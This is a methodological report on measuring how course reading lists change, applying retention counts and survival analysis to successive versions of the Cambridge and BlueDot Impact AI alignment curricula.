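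Biasi and Ma average a syllabus's similarity to all the articles in an older three-year window, and do the same for a recent window. They set the windows separately for each field, from the ages of the works that its articles cite. The recent window is typically centred two years before the syllabus and the older one sixteen years before it, though the older one ranges from twelve years in medicine to 36 in religion. The *education-innovation gap* is

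100 × (average similarity to older articles) / (average similarity to recent articles)

Their later papers invert the ratio and call it *frontier knowledge proximity*, so a higher score means newer content. Using a ratio removes most of the effect of writing style. A long syllabus full of academic terms may resemble all research more closely, but this raises both the numerator and the denominator.

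A toy example shows what the weights do. Suppose a programming course in 2020 spends most of its time on algorithms and mentions one old language (Visual Basic) and one newer one (Julia). Suppose also that there are 1,000 earlier documents. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses only one older article and one recent one, and the same weights for every document.

| Term | Earlier documents with the term | Weight | Count in syllabus | Count in older article | Count in recent article |
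|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| algorithm | 900 | 0.105 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Visual Basic | 50 | 3.00 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Julia | 50 | 3.00 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Without the weights, the syllabus has a similarity of 0.985 to the older article and 0.649 to the recent one, so its proximity score is 100 × 0.649 / 0.985, or 66. The course looks badly dated mainly because the older article uses the word "algorithm" twice as often.

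With the weights, the syllabus becomes (0.84, 3.00, 3.00), the older article (0.84, 5.99, 0) and the recent article (0.42, 0, 17.97). The syllabus now has a similarity of 0.714 to the older article and 0.698 to the recent one, and the score is 98. This rates the course as almost evenly balanced, which is reasonable because it mentions each language once.

The weighting is meant to keep courses from looking old because they teach classics. Biasi and Ma's example is ordinary least squares, the standard technique for fitting a line to data. It is an old idea, but so many courses and papers mention it that it barely affects the score. But an old idea that few documents mention keeps a high weight, so a course that teaches it will look old.

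Biasi and Ma compared the gap with the average age of the readings on each syllabus. The correlation was positive, as expected, but only 0.11. It rose to 0.17 for the longest graduate syllabi, where the reading list should describe the course better. Biasi and Ma attribute the weak correlation to the many syllabi that cite little besides a textbook. Even so, it is a reason not to treat the age of the readings as a substitute for the age of a course's content.

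### Courses, instructors and students

In the 2023 revision of the paper, the middle half of the syllabi had gaps between 89.8 and 97.7, a range of 7.9 points. To interpret the points, Biasi and Ma took 100,000 syllabi, gradually replaced words typical of older articles with words typical of recent ones, and recalculated the gaps. By this conversion, a difference of 7.9 points was equivalent to replacing about 70% of a typical syllabus's content.

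The conversion from points to share of content replaced is less stable than the scores. *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success* (Biasi and Ma, 2025) adds 469,100 syllabi from seven public universities in Texas. The middle half of these also spans 7.9 points, which the main text equates to replacing about 30% of the content. The introduction to the same draft gives 79% for the same difference. The evidence that courses differ considerably is therefore stronger than the estimates of how much of their content differs.

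Biasi and Ma also estimated how much of the variation is due to instructors, courses, fields, years and schools, by adding each factor to every possible combination of the others and averaging the improvement in fit. The share due to instructors was 40 to 50% in the October 2021 version and 25% in the 2023 revision when all five factors were included. In the 2025 draft it is 39% for the Open Syllabus sample and 21% for Texas, where the course explains 26%. The school never explains more than 4%, so two courses at the same university can easily differ more than the averages of two universities do.

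However, a new instructor changes the average course very little. In the 2023 revision, a course's gap was flat in the years before a change of instructor and then fell by about 0.2 points. The fall averaged 0.13 points over all the years after the change, about 2% of the standard deviation (the typical distance of a course from the mean). In the 2025 draft, the fall is 0.06 points, less than twice its standard error. These small averages are consistent with the large share for instructors, because some new instructors bring a course up to date and others make it older, and these changes largely cancel.

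The direction of the change depends partly on who takes over the course. Instructors who publish more, and those whose research is closer to the course topic, tend to teach newer material, though these effects are also a small fraction of a standard deviation.

Early versions of the work compared students only by school. Graduates of schools with more current courses were more likely to earn doctorates and produced more patents, but this may be because those schools attract different students. The 2026 version of *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success* links 459,415 Texas syllabi to individual students' records and uses 107 million publications to measure how current the courses are.

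In their 2025 draft, Biasi and Ma use the fact that students in Texas can normally see last term's syllabus when they register for a course, but not the new one. Suppose two students choose courses that looked equally current last term, and one of the instructors then updates the syllabus. Neither student could have chosen a course because of the update, so a later difference between them is less likely to come from their own ambition or ability. Biasi and Ma apply this to whole transcripts by controlling for last year's scores for the courses a student took and those the student could have taken. They also remove stable differences between instructors.

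In that draft, an increase of one standard deviation in average proximity raised the graduation rate by 2.8 percentage points, from a base of 77%. Earnings rose by about 3% in the first three years after graduation and by about 7% in the three years after that. But among students whose admission test scores were in the lowest fifth, the graduation rate fell by 1.3 points.

The 2026 paper again finds higher completion and earnings, and also finds better grades and a shorter time to finish a degree. In the 2025 draft, the effect on graduate-school attendance was largest for students from poorer families, whereas the 2026 paper finds larger returns for students with stronger preparation and more family resources. Because the two versions differ on who gains most, the average benefits look more dependable than the differences between groups.

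The design accounts well for students' choices but less well for other changes instructors make. An instructor who rewrites a syllabus may also improve the lectures and exercises that term, and the comparison would include the benefits of those improvements in the estimated effect of newer content. The score also doesn't show which readings an instructor replaced. Results from students in semester-long degree courses may not apply to participants in a six-week reading group, so the findings are only weak evidence that AI safety courses would benefit from more frequent revision.

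### The missing turnover figure

A brief search found no studies, in any field, that report what share of its readings a course keeps from one year to the next. This is surprising because much of the necessary data exists. Open Syllabus has documents from 8,648 institutions in 152 countries, and about half of its syllabi contain assigned readings.

Gaps in the archive would make such a study harder. Biasi and Ma estimate that their sample covers about 5% of the courses at the institutions in it, with selective universities over-represented. The sample also grew from 17,479 syllabi in 2000 to 190,874 in 2018, so long histories are scarce. The courses in their analysis of instructor changes appear in about three different years on average. That is enough to calculate turnover over a year or two, but not to observe a long half-life for most courses.

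That analysis comes closest to following the same course through time. Biasi and Ma infer from the flat scores before a change of instructor that people who teach a course for many years tend not to change it. This is plausible, but an instructor who replaced half of the readings with others of similar age and vocabulary could also have a flat score. The scores are evidence of how current the content was, but they are consistent with almost any retention rate.

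Other work with the archive measures different things. *Course-Skill Atlas* (2024) uses more than three million American syllabi to track the skills that courses teach. In his opinion essay *The Great Syllabus Stagnation*, Robbins quotes a 2024 study of Open Syllabus data as finding that computer science and mathematics syllabi are "staying stagnant" while employers' needs change. This report relies on Robbins's account of that study. Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that readings stay the same, because a course can teach the same skills from new readings.

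Robbins offers an explanation for low turnover, which is that an instructor who has to teach an unfamiliar course at short notice will look for a syllabus online or ask a colleague for one. Old readings can then stay on a syllabus when the instructor changes, even if new instructors on average bring courses slightly closer to current research. AI safety groups that adapt a public curriculum are in a similar position.

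*Quantifying the Online Long-Term Interest in Research* (2022) uses appearances on syllabi as one measure of interest in research papers from 1920 to 2016. It found that older articles had more influence on education than recent ones. This is consistent with teachers keeping readings for a long time, but older articles have also had more years to get onto syllabi.

In literary studies, Fredner and Porter (2024), in *Counting on The Norton Anthology of American Literature*, built a database of every author and work the anthology's editors had ever selected, over about half a century. The biggest structural change was a large increase in the number of authors. An anthology can keep an old author and add a new one by printing more pages, so its retention rate would be a poor benchmark for a syllabus.

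### Adapting the text method to AI safety

Biasi and Ma's method would need a different set of articles to score an AI safety course. They take the research frontier from highly cited peer-reviewed journals, which have already selected what counts as research. For AI safety, someone would have to assemble a dated collection of forum posts, preprints and transcripts of recorded talks, and decide which ones count as research. Forum votes could be a substitute for journal selection, but they measure popularity with the forum's readers.

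The time windows would also have to change. Even in medicine, the older window is centred twelve years before the syllabus. For an AI safety course in 2021 that would be 2009, when there was very little AI safety writing to compare it with. Shorter windows, such as one and five years, would be more practical. Nobody has measured the ages of the works that forum posts cite, so the choice would be partly arbitrary, and researchers would need to check whether different windows gave the same ranking of courses.

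Building the dictionary would also be difficult, since forum posts don't come with authors' keywords. A dictionary from machine-learning papers would miss many terms specific to AI safety. Changes in terminology would cause errors too. Researchers have used both "deceptive alignment" and "scheming" for an AI system that pretends to share its developers' goals, so a course that switched from the older term to the newer one would appear to have new content.

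The choice of documents would also affect the weights. "Instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals can lead an AI to seek the same resources, is a classic in AI safety but rare elsewhere. It would have a high weight in a collection covering all of computer science, so a course that assigned Bostrom's chapter on it would look old. If the collection covered only AI safety, the weight would be low and the chapter would hardly affect how old the course looked.

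Many AI safety lists have too little text of their own to analyse. The average syllabus in the Open Syllabus sample contains 420 different dictionary terms, far more than a page of thirty titles with a sentence about each would. One could analyse the full text of the readings instead, but then a long report would outweigh several short posts unless each reading counted equally.

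## How to count what survives a revision

Counting readings avoids most of these problems, because it needs only the titles on two dated versions of a list. The researcher dates both versions, lists the core readings of the earlier one and chooses a matching rule, which states when two entries are the same reading. The researcher then looks up each reading in the later version, codes it as kept (still core), demoted (now a further reading) or removed, and calculates the retention rate from the number kept. Ngo's Cambridge lists of November 2021 and late 2022 make a good worked example, because reasonable people could disagree about several of the entries.

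### Dating the versions

The announcement of the 2021 list went up on 20 October, according to a link under *AI Governance Course*, the post that introduced a parallel governance course. But the available copy has notes dated 29 November and 10 December, and Ngo planned to keep updating the list until shortly before the next cohort started in January. The later list has no date either, but it invites applications for a cohort starting in February 2023, so Ngo must have written it before then. The two versions are about a year apart, though ten or fifteen months would also fit.

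Organisers also edit pages between these dates. After the 2021 announcement, a participant from the first round objected that the required readings for week 2 assumed AGI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed and swapped in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Anyone who had saved the page a few days earlier would have a slightly different starting list.

At least one other version of the curriculum came between the two lists compared here. A reader who worked through the curriculum from July to early September 2022 explains in *summaries alignment fundamentals curriculum* that some summaries are missing partly because the curriculum changed along the way. A reading added in spring 2022 and removed by the autumn could be missing from both lists. Discussion materials can change even faster. *Template Session Plans* (2024), a set of activities for a later alignment course, tells facilitators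 to copy each plan just before the session because the organisers often improve the plans mid-course.

Old versions can also disappear. The post *AI Governance Course* later dropped its "largely outdated information" and linked to the new curriculum instead. Anyone planning to measure turnover should save a dated copy at the same point in every run, such as the first day, and count later edits as part of the next version.

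### Deciding when two readings are the same

The main rule is that two entries match if they have the same authors, present the same piece of work, and assign overlapping parts of it. The format doesn't matter, so a blog post matches the paper it summarises. A video by somebody else on the same idea does not match. For example, Ngo offers a video by Miles as a more accessible introduction to a problem that Hubinger and colleagues describe in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. If the video had replaced that text on the core list, the text would count as lost.

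Two readings in week 5 show why someone might want a stricter rule, because they covered the same research in 2021 and 2022 but in different texts. In 2021, participants read 45 minutes of a paper on summarising books and a 15-minute blog post on AI debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a person judges. In 2022, participants read a five-minute blog post about the book research and 35 minutes of the debate paper.

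Long works can appear as several entries. The 2021 list assigns the introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization* in week 2 and its part on deceptive alignment in week 3. These parts don't overlap, so they count as two readings. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* has one entry in 2021 and two in late 2022, when a section on control was added. That section counts as a new reading. An entry that offers different texts to beginners and to people who know the subject counts as one reading.

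### The count for weeks 1 to 5

The first five weeks cover the same topics in both versions. The minutes in the table are the reading times listed in 2021.

| Week | Core reading in November 2021 | Minutes | Status in late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four background claims | 15 | Kept |
| 1 | AGI safety from first principles, sections 1, 2 and 2.1 | 20 | Kept, as "sections 1 and 2" |
| 1 | The Bitter Lesson | 15 | Kept |
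| 1 | Forecasting transformative AI | 30 | Kept |
| 2 | Specification gaming | 15 | Kept |
| 2 | Risks from Learned Optimization, introduction | 30 | Demoted |
| 2 | Superintelligence, chapter 7 | 45 | Kept |
| 2 | Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?, sections 2 and 3 | 25 | Demoted |
| 3 | What failure looks like | 20 | Kept |
| 3 | Intelligence explosion, pages 10–15 | 15 | Kept |
| 3 | AI alignment landscape | 30 | Kept |
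| 3 | Risks from Learned Optimization, deceptive alignment | 45 | Demoted |
| 4 | Imitation learning lecture, part 1 | 20 | Kept |
| 4 | Deep RL from human preferences (blog post) | 15 | Kept |
| 4 | Learning to summarise with human feedback (blog post) | 25 | Demoted |
| 4 | Inverse reinforcement learning | not listed | Demoted in part |
| 5 | Recursively summarising books (paper) | 45 | Kept, as a blog post |
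| 5 | Factored cognition | 20 | Kept |
| 5 | AI safety via debate (blog post) | 15 | Kept, as a paper |
| 5 | Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts | 40 | Kept |

After about a year, fifteen of the twenty readings are still core, so retention is 75% and turnover is 25%. The other five moved to the further readings. The entry on inverse reinforcement learning, a way of working out people's goals from their behaviour, is a partial case because only a paper on a variant of the method remains.

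The same fifteen readings make up only 60% of the 25 core readings on the late-2022 list for these weeks. Both percentages are correct, but only the 75% is a retention rate. The listed reading time fell from 485 to 445 minutes even though the number of readings rose. Neither total is complete, because one 2021 entry has no listed time, and in 2022 participants also chose a full paper to read in week 4.

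### From retention to half-life

If readings leave at a constant rate, the decay formula for atoms also applies to a syllabus. The share left after t years is r = (1/2)^(t/T), where T is the half-life. Taking logarithms gives ln r = −(t/T) ln 2, and therefore

T = t × ln 2 / (−ln r)

With r = 0.75 and t = 1, the half-life is 0.693 / 0.288, or about 2.4 years. Uncertainty in the dates alone can change this result. At the same retention rate, the half-life is 2.0 years if the versions are ten months apart and 3.0 years if they are fifteen months apart.

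The choice of rule matters even more. The half-lives below all assume a gap of one year.

| How the readings are counted | Kept | Retention | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same idea, any authors | 17 of 20 | 85% | 4.3 |
| Main rule, each long work counted once | 15 of 19 | 79% | 2.9 |
| Main rule | 15 of 20 | 75% | 2.4 |
| Main rule, weighted by reading time | 360 of 485 minutes | 74% | 2.3 |
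| Main rule, weeks 1 to 7 | 19 of 28 | 68% | 1.8 |
| Main rule, plus same format | 13 of 20 | 65% | 1.6 |
| Main rule, plus same format and same sections | 12 of 20 | 60% | 1.4 |

The strictest count may be too strict. It counts *AGI safety from first principles* as lost because the assigned sections changed from "sections 1, 2 and 2.1" to "sections 1 and 2", but both versions list the reading at 20 minutes, so perhaps only the wording changed.

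Under matching by idea, both parts of *Risks from Learned Optimization* count as surviving, because in late 2022 Ngo covers their ideas with newer texts: a paper by Langosco and colleagues on AI systems that learn the wrong goal, and a post by Steinhardt that discusses deceptive alignment. This rule helps show whether topics last. It can't show how long a reading lasts, because an editor could replace every text on the list and still have a retention rate of 100%.

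Weighting by time hardly changes the result for this pair. The weights should all come from the earlier version, because listed times can change between versions. The time for Bostrom's chapter fell from 45 minutes to 25, and the time for *The Bitter Lesson* fell from 15 to 5, though the texts had presumably not become shorter.

Including weeks 6 and 7 lowers retention because only four of their eight core readings stayed core. Three of the others became further readings. The fourth, Bostrom's *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, had the longest listed time, at 60 minutes, and is the only one of the 28 to disappear from the list completely. Ngo had reorganised these weeks, giving interpretability its own week and combining agent foundations, governance and careers in another. The 75% figure therefore covers turnover only within topics that stayed on the course, and leaves out most of what a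 course loses when an editor changes the topics.

### How uncertain the estimate is

The 75% figure is exact for these twenty readings under the main rule, but it is uncertain when used to estimate an underlying rate, for instance to predict the next revision. The Wilson method, a standard way to put a range around a proportion from a small sample, gives a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.89 for 15 out of 20, which corresponds to half-lives of 1.1 to 5.8 years.

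Even this range is too narrow, because the method assumes twenty independent decisions, but one editor made them all and probably made some of them together. Two of the five demotions were parts of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and Ngo has written that he wanted simpler follow-up material without "mesa-optimisers", a concept from that work.

If the decisions about the four readings in each week have a correlation of ρ, the twenty readings provide roughly as much information as 20 / (1 + 3ρ) independent ones. If ρ were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, this would be about 10.5 readings, and the half-life could be anywhere from 0.9 to 8 years. A single pair of versions can therefore rule out a half-life of a few months or of several decades, but not much else.

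### Survival curves for several versions

With three or more versions, you can combine all the readings in a survival curve. Readings join at different revisions, so each one's survival time starts when it enters the core list. A reading that is still core in the last version is censored, as in the medical studies.

Leaving out the survivors makes the half-life far too short. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, studied 27.3 million web addresses from the Internet Archive and reported a half-life of nine years for websites' top-level pages and one year for deeper pages. But they calculated these curves only for 7.4 million addresses that were dead in 2023, when about 35% of the full sample was still alive. Applied to Ngo's list, this method would use only the five demoted readings and give a half-life of at most about a year, although three-quarters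 of the list was still in place.

Readings that were already on the list when the records begin cause the opposite error. *The Bitter Lesson* may have been core before November 2021, since the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which seems to derive from an earlier Cambridge version, also requires it. Other readings may have been added in the first round and dropped before the autumn, in which case neither of Ngo's two lists would include them as core. Statisticians call this *left truncation*. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* gives the example of a fleet of power transformers monitored since 1980, whose data exclude any transformer that failed before then.

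*Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* calls the resulting error an immortality bias. The calculation includes a period in which the subjects could not have died, because anyone who had died would never have entered the study. The standard survival curve is then too high, as *Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* explains for patients who join a study some time after diagnosis. Counting each subject as at risk only while under observation corrects the error.

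This made-up example has versions at years 0, 1 and 2. At year 0, the list has ten new readings and eleven that, according to an old announcement, joined a year earlier. Six more join at year 1. The eleven older readings are missing from the first row of the table because nobody observed their first year.

| Time on the core list | Readings at risk | Lost | Share surviving the year | Share surviving since entry |
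|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 16 | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Second year | 20 | 4 | 80% | 60% |
| Third year | 8 | 2 | 75% | 45% |

The last column is the running product of the yearly shares, and it falls below one half during the third year. Wrongly including the eleven older readings in the first row would raise the number at risk to 27 but leave the losses at four. The curve would then end at 51%, and the half-life would seem to be more than three years.

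This correction requires the date when each older reading joined the list. If nobody knows those dates, the analyst can measure each reading's survival from the date of the first version instead. This gives the half-life of readings already on the list, which may differ from that of newly added readings.

We can only narrow a reading's exit date to the gap between the last version that lists it and the first that doesn't. Garg and colleagues had the same problem with archived pages and used the latest possible date, so their lifespans are upper bounds. With one version a year, counting in whole years is simpler, as in the table.

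Some readings may return after being dropped. Garg and colleagues measured each page's life up to the first failure after its last successful visit, so a page that vanished and came back counts as alive throughout. For a syllabus, it is better to end a reading's life at its first exit and report returns separately, since any removal might otherwise turn out to be temporary. The retention rate between two versions ignores gaps because it depends only on whether a reading is core on both dates, so retention over two years can be higher than the product of the two yearly rates.

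### When the rate is not constant

The half-life of 2.4 years is based on the assumption that every reading has the same chance of being dropped each year. Suppose instead that half of a list is classics, which an editor drops at a rate of 5% a year, and the other half is topical readings, which the editor drops at 45% a year. Retention in the first year is still 75%, but the yearly rate then rises because classics make up a growing share of the readings that remain.

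| Years after the first version | Share left at a constant rate | Share left in the mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 56% | 60% |
| 3 | 42% | 51% |
| 4 | 32% | 45% |

The mixed list has a half-life of about 3.2 years. Its losses slow down because the topical readings go first, leaving mostly classics. Losses can slow much more sharply among web pages. Of 361 pages picked at random in December 1996, 124 still responded in February 2001 and 122 in May 2003. The implied half-life is 2.7 years for the first period and 96 years for the second, though some pages had come back in the meantime, which masked the loss of others.

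A researcher can test for a constant rate by following one starting version through at least two later ones and plotting ln r against time. The plot is a straight line if the rate is constant and a curve that flattens if the list is mixed. For a list of twenty readings, the two patterns in the table would leave about six and nine readings after four years. Chance typically moves such a count by about two, so data from one course could easily be too little to tell the patterns apart.

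Courses also lose readings in batches, at each revision. A course with one revision a year and 75% retention has 56% of its readings left after the second revision and 42% after the third. Its calculated half-life of 2.4 years falls between those revisions, when no readings are dropped. The half-life is still useful for comparing courses, but the retention rate is more useful to a maintainer planning the next revision.

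### What a test for falling turnover needs

You need several intervals between versions to show that turnover is falling. Two intervals allow only one comparison, and the later turnover rate would be lower about half the time by chance. With no trend and every order equally likely, three rates would fall in sequence one time in six, and four rates one time in 24. Measuring four rates requires five versions of the same course.

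The intervals will rarely be the same length, so the rates need converting to a common period. If a share r of the readings survives t years, the annual retention rate is r^(1/t). A course that keeps 85% of its readings over eight months and then 70% over the next eighteen has annual retention rates of 78% and 79%, so it changed at about the same pace in both periods.

The matching rule also has to stay the same throughout. In the Cambridge comparison, retention for the same two lists ranged from 60% to 85%, depending on the rule. If someone coded the early versions strictly and the later ones loosely, turnover would seem to fall even if the editor's habits had not changed. It would help to have two people code each version independently, without knowing its date, and to publish the entries they disagreed on.

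Differences in follow-up time can also create a false trend. Garg and colleagues found a median lifespan of 8.8 years for dead top-level pages and 2.6 years for those first archived between 2012 and 2021, and took this as a sign that newer pages have shorter lives. But a page first archived in 2012 and dead by 2023 can't have lasted more than eleven years, and the newer pages that will last longest are not dead yet, so the median excludes them. At least part of the difference comes from this shorter follow-up. A fair comparison of old and new readings would follow both for the same length of time.

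Turnover can also fall because long-lasting readings accumulate on the list, which has little to do with the field. Suppose the editor of the mixed list always fills the gaps with equal numbers of classics and topical readings. Classics rarely leave, so their share grows, and turnover drops from 25% in the first year to 21% in the second and eventually to 9%, although a new reading of either type lasts no longer than before. To find out whether newer texts are lasting longer, one has to compare readings that have been on the list for the same time, for example by tracking what share of each year's additions survives its first revision.

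The biggest obstacle is the small number of readings. A study would need about 250 independent readings in each interval to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in turnover from 25% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 46 to detect a fall from 25% to 5%. The Cambridge list has 28 core readings in its seven main weeks, so a study of one course could detect only a very large change, and detecting a modest one would require combining several courses.

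## One alignment course followed from 2021 to 2026

The Cambridge curriculum has the longest series of versions available for such a test. Ngo's lists and the courses that BlueDot Impact later built from them give five intervals between versions, barely enough to look for a trend. The organisers did not archive every version, and several copies lack whole units.

### The versions and their gaps

The oldest list in the series is the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, another group's adaptation of the Cambridge syllabus. It links to a podcast episode from 17 February 2021, so the adapters finished it after the first Cambridge round had started in January. They probably split one week of the course in two, since the first round had seven weekly discussions and the adaptation has eight weeks of readings. Weeks 3 and 4 of the adaptation both cover threat models (accounts of how AI could cause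 a catastrophe) and have the same introduction and exercises. The adapters may also have changed which readings were required.

Independent evidence supports one entry. The adaptation requires *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* in week 2, and the first-round participant who objected to Ngo's week 2 readings in late 2021 also remembered it as a required reading.

The next two versions date from November 2021 and late 2022. There are two differing copies of the 2023 version. One is in Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, and the other is in BlueDot Impact's archive. Reynolds took the course in 2021 and was offered paid work as a facilitator in 2022 and 2023. The summary lists 33 different core readings in weeks 2 to 6, and 25 of them are also core in the archive.

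BlueDot Impact may have edited the list later in 2023, but the archive may also be faulty. Of the eight readings that differ, four became further readings and four are missing from the archive: Bostrom's chapter, an essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a video on inner alignment and a paper on finding latent knowledge in language models. These four missing readings are all on the lists for the next course, and moving them there may have removed them from the old pages. The counts below use the archive, because it is the organiser's own record and includes the further readings, with Reynolds's copy as a check.

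The following year is harder to reconstruct because BlueDot Impact ran the course in March, June and October 2024 and changed it each time. Between the March and June runs, it dropped the introductory week on machine learning. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that the June run lasted until October. That run had a new session on robustness, unlearning and control. BlueDot Impact then planned significant changes to session 2 for the October run.

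The surviving unit pages seem to come from the end of this sequence. Their session 2 readings match those in *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), a participant's notes from December 2024. TAISI, a group in Toronto, was still using what it called almost a copy of the course in autumn 2025.

The newest version is from *Technical AI Safety*, the course that followed. Its pages are undated, but one lists a piece on detecting and reducing scheming that OpenAI published in September 2025, so the list must be from then or later. BlueDot Impact divides the first unit into four parts, and the series includes a reading list for only one of them.

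| Version | Date | Copy used | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | After 17 February 2021 | *Technical AI Safety Reading List* | An adaptation; the original is missing |
| November 2021 | October to December 2021 | Ngo's public outline | Further readings |
| Late 2022 | Before February 2023 | Ngo's archived curriculum | A version from mid-2022 is missing |
| Early 2023 | First cohort of 2023 | Reynolds | Most further readings |
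| 2023 | After early 2023, before the 2024 course | BlueDot Impact, units 1 to 6 | Unit 7 and the exact date |
| 2024–25 | Probably October 2024 or later | BlueDot Impact, units 2, 3, 4 and 6 | The other units; the March and June 2024 lists |
| Technical AI Safety | September 2025 or later | BlueDot Impact, parts of units 1, 2 and 4 | Most of unit 1, some of unit 2, all of units 3 and 5 |

### Recounting the first interval

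The early-2021 adaptation has 21 required readings, and eleven of them were core in November 2021. That is a retention rate of 52%.

| Kept | No longer core |
|---|---|
| AGI safety from first principles | Three impacts of machine intelligence |
| The Bitter Lesson | Will humans build goal-directed agents? |
| The superintelligent will | What multipolar failure looks like |
| Risks from Learned Optimization, introduction | Optimisation and the intelligence explosion |
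| Risks from Learned Optimization, deceptive alignment | A summary of assistance games |
| What failure looks like | An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI |
| Imitation learning lecture | Humans consulting HCH |
| Deep RL from human preferences | Open questions in creating safe open-ended AI |
| AI safety via debate | Risks from AI: structure, accident, misuse |
| Embedded agents | Governance research agenda, AI politics section |
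| Chris Olah's views on AGI safety | |

The only doubtful match is *The superintelligent will*. The adaptation links to a paper by Bostrom, while Ngo assigned the chapter of the same name in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It counts as kept under the main rule because the chapter presents the same argument. Under a stricter rule, ten of the 21 readings would count as kept, or 48%.

If the two lists are nine months apart, 52% retention is equivalent to an annual rate of 42%. The gap may be shorter, because Ngo revised the curriculum for a second round that summer and again in the autumn, and the adapters could have worked from either of the earlier versions. With a gap of six months, the annual rate would be only 27%.

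The adapters may also have caused some of the turnover. If they added two of the ten lost readings, Ngo kept eleven of the nineteen others, or 58%, and the figure would change again if they also left out any original readings. This interval is therefore the least reliable in the series, which matters because a trend depends heavily on its first point.

### Retention after 2022

The comparison from November 2021 to late 2022 gave 75% for weeks 1 to 5 and 68% for weeks 1 to 7. The later versions lack complete lists for some weeks, so the series is limited to the three topics that survive best. These are why alignment is hard, scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily check) and interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model).

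The topics don't correspond neatly to units. Ngo's late-2022 *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* covers the first topic in two weeks and each of the others in one. In the 2023 archive, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* and *Unit 3* explain why alignment is hard and include some readings on human feedback. *Unit 4* and *Unit 5* cover scalable oversight, and *Unit 6* covers interpretability.

BlueDot Impact's 2024–25 course has one unit each on alignment (Unit 2), oversight (Unit 4) and interpretability (Unit 6), and a separate unit on human feedback. In its *Technical AI Safety* course, the available part of Unit 1 is titled "Building AI safely is hard". Part of Unit 2 covers oversight, and both parts of Unit 4 cover interpretability, one on how AI thinks and the other on interpretability in practice.

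The main matching rule applies throughout. A reading that moved to another unit still counts as kept if it stayed core, and one that appears twice counts once. The 2023 pages have 30 core entries on these topics but 26 different readings.

| Interval | Why alignment is hard | Scalable oversight | Interpretability | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 to November 2021 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 6 of 11 (55%) |
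| November 2021 to late 2022 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Late 2022 to 2023 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| 2023 to 2024–25 | 0 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| 2024–25 to Technical AI Safety | Incomplete | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 9 (22%) |

The totals for the first two intervals are close to those for longer lists (52% and 68%), so the choice of topics probably doesn't distort the series much.

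The result for the third interval depends on which 2023 copy is right. Reynolds's copy lists 14 of the 19 late-2022 readings (74%) as core, while the archived copy lists 58%. One match is uncertain in both copies. Ngo's list included a section on control from *AGI safety from first principles*. In 2023, the work appears without section numbers in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, which introduces artificial general intelligence. The section on control is counted as lost, on the assumption that the 2023 entry meant the opening sections.

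The rate for the next interval is 12% with either copy. Three of the archive's 26 readings were still core in 2024–25: *Zoom In*, *AI safety via debate* and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Of the 33 readings in Reynolds's copy, four were still core: the same three and Cotra's essay.

Of the 23 readings that left the core, 15 became further readings. The other eight are not on any of the four available lists for 2024–25. Some could have moved to a unit whose list is missing. For example, a paper on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) would have fitted well in the new session on robustness. Even if all eight had remained core readings in the missing units, retention would have been 42%, lower than in any earlier interval.

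Part of the loss occurred because the course had room for fewer readings. BlueDot Impact cut scalable oversight from ten core readings to four, and the topic's listed time from 200 minutes to 100, so it had to drop at least six readings from that topic. The other topics and the new unit on human feedback together had room for as many readings as before. BlueDot Impact could therefore have kept 20 of the 26 readings, but it kept only three.

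The total for the last interval leaves out the topic of why alignment is hard. Two of the topic's seven readings are still core in the part of *Technical AI Safety* whose reading list survives. The other five are not on that list but could be in the unit's three missing parts. Including the topic would make the total between four and nine out of sixteen, or 25% to 56%.

The human-feedback unit gives an extra comparison for this interval. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* had four core readings in 2024–25. In the new course's *Unit 2*, one of them is still core (a video about a GPT-2 training accident), two are further readings, and one is no longer listed. The proportion still core, one in four, is close to the rate for the two complete topics.

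The next table converts these rates to annual ones. The ranges reflect only the uncertain dates.

| Interval | Assumed gap | Annual retention | Range for other plausible gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 to November 2021 | 9 months | 45% | 30% to 48% |
| November 2021 to late 2022 | 12 months | 71% | 67% to 76% |
| Late 2022 to 2023 | 12 months | 58% | 34% to 58% |
| 2023 to 2024–25 | 12 months | 12% | 12% to 24% |
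| 2024–25 to Technical AI Safety | 18 months | 37% | 22% to 47% |

The rates in the middle rows both depend on the date of the 2023 list. If the archive shows the list as it stood in the middle of that year, the interval before it was about six months and the one after it about eighteen. The annual retention rates would then be 34% and 24%, much closer together than 58% and 12%. Leaving out the 2023 list avoids this problem. Three of the 19 readings from late 2022 were still core two years later, which is a retention rate of about 40% a year.

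### The lives of single readings

The table below lists eight individual readings, because the percentages don't show how each one came and went. "Absent" means that the reading is on neither the core nor the further list, and "unknown" means that the relevant list is missing.

| Reading | Early 2021 | Nov. 2021 | Late 2022 | Early 2023 | 2023 archive | 2024–25 | Technical AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
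| Zoom In | Further | Core | Core | Core | Core | Core | Absent |
| What failure looks like | Core | Core | Core | Core | Core | Further | Further |
| AI safety via debate | Core | Core | Core | Core | Core | Core | Absent |
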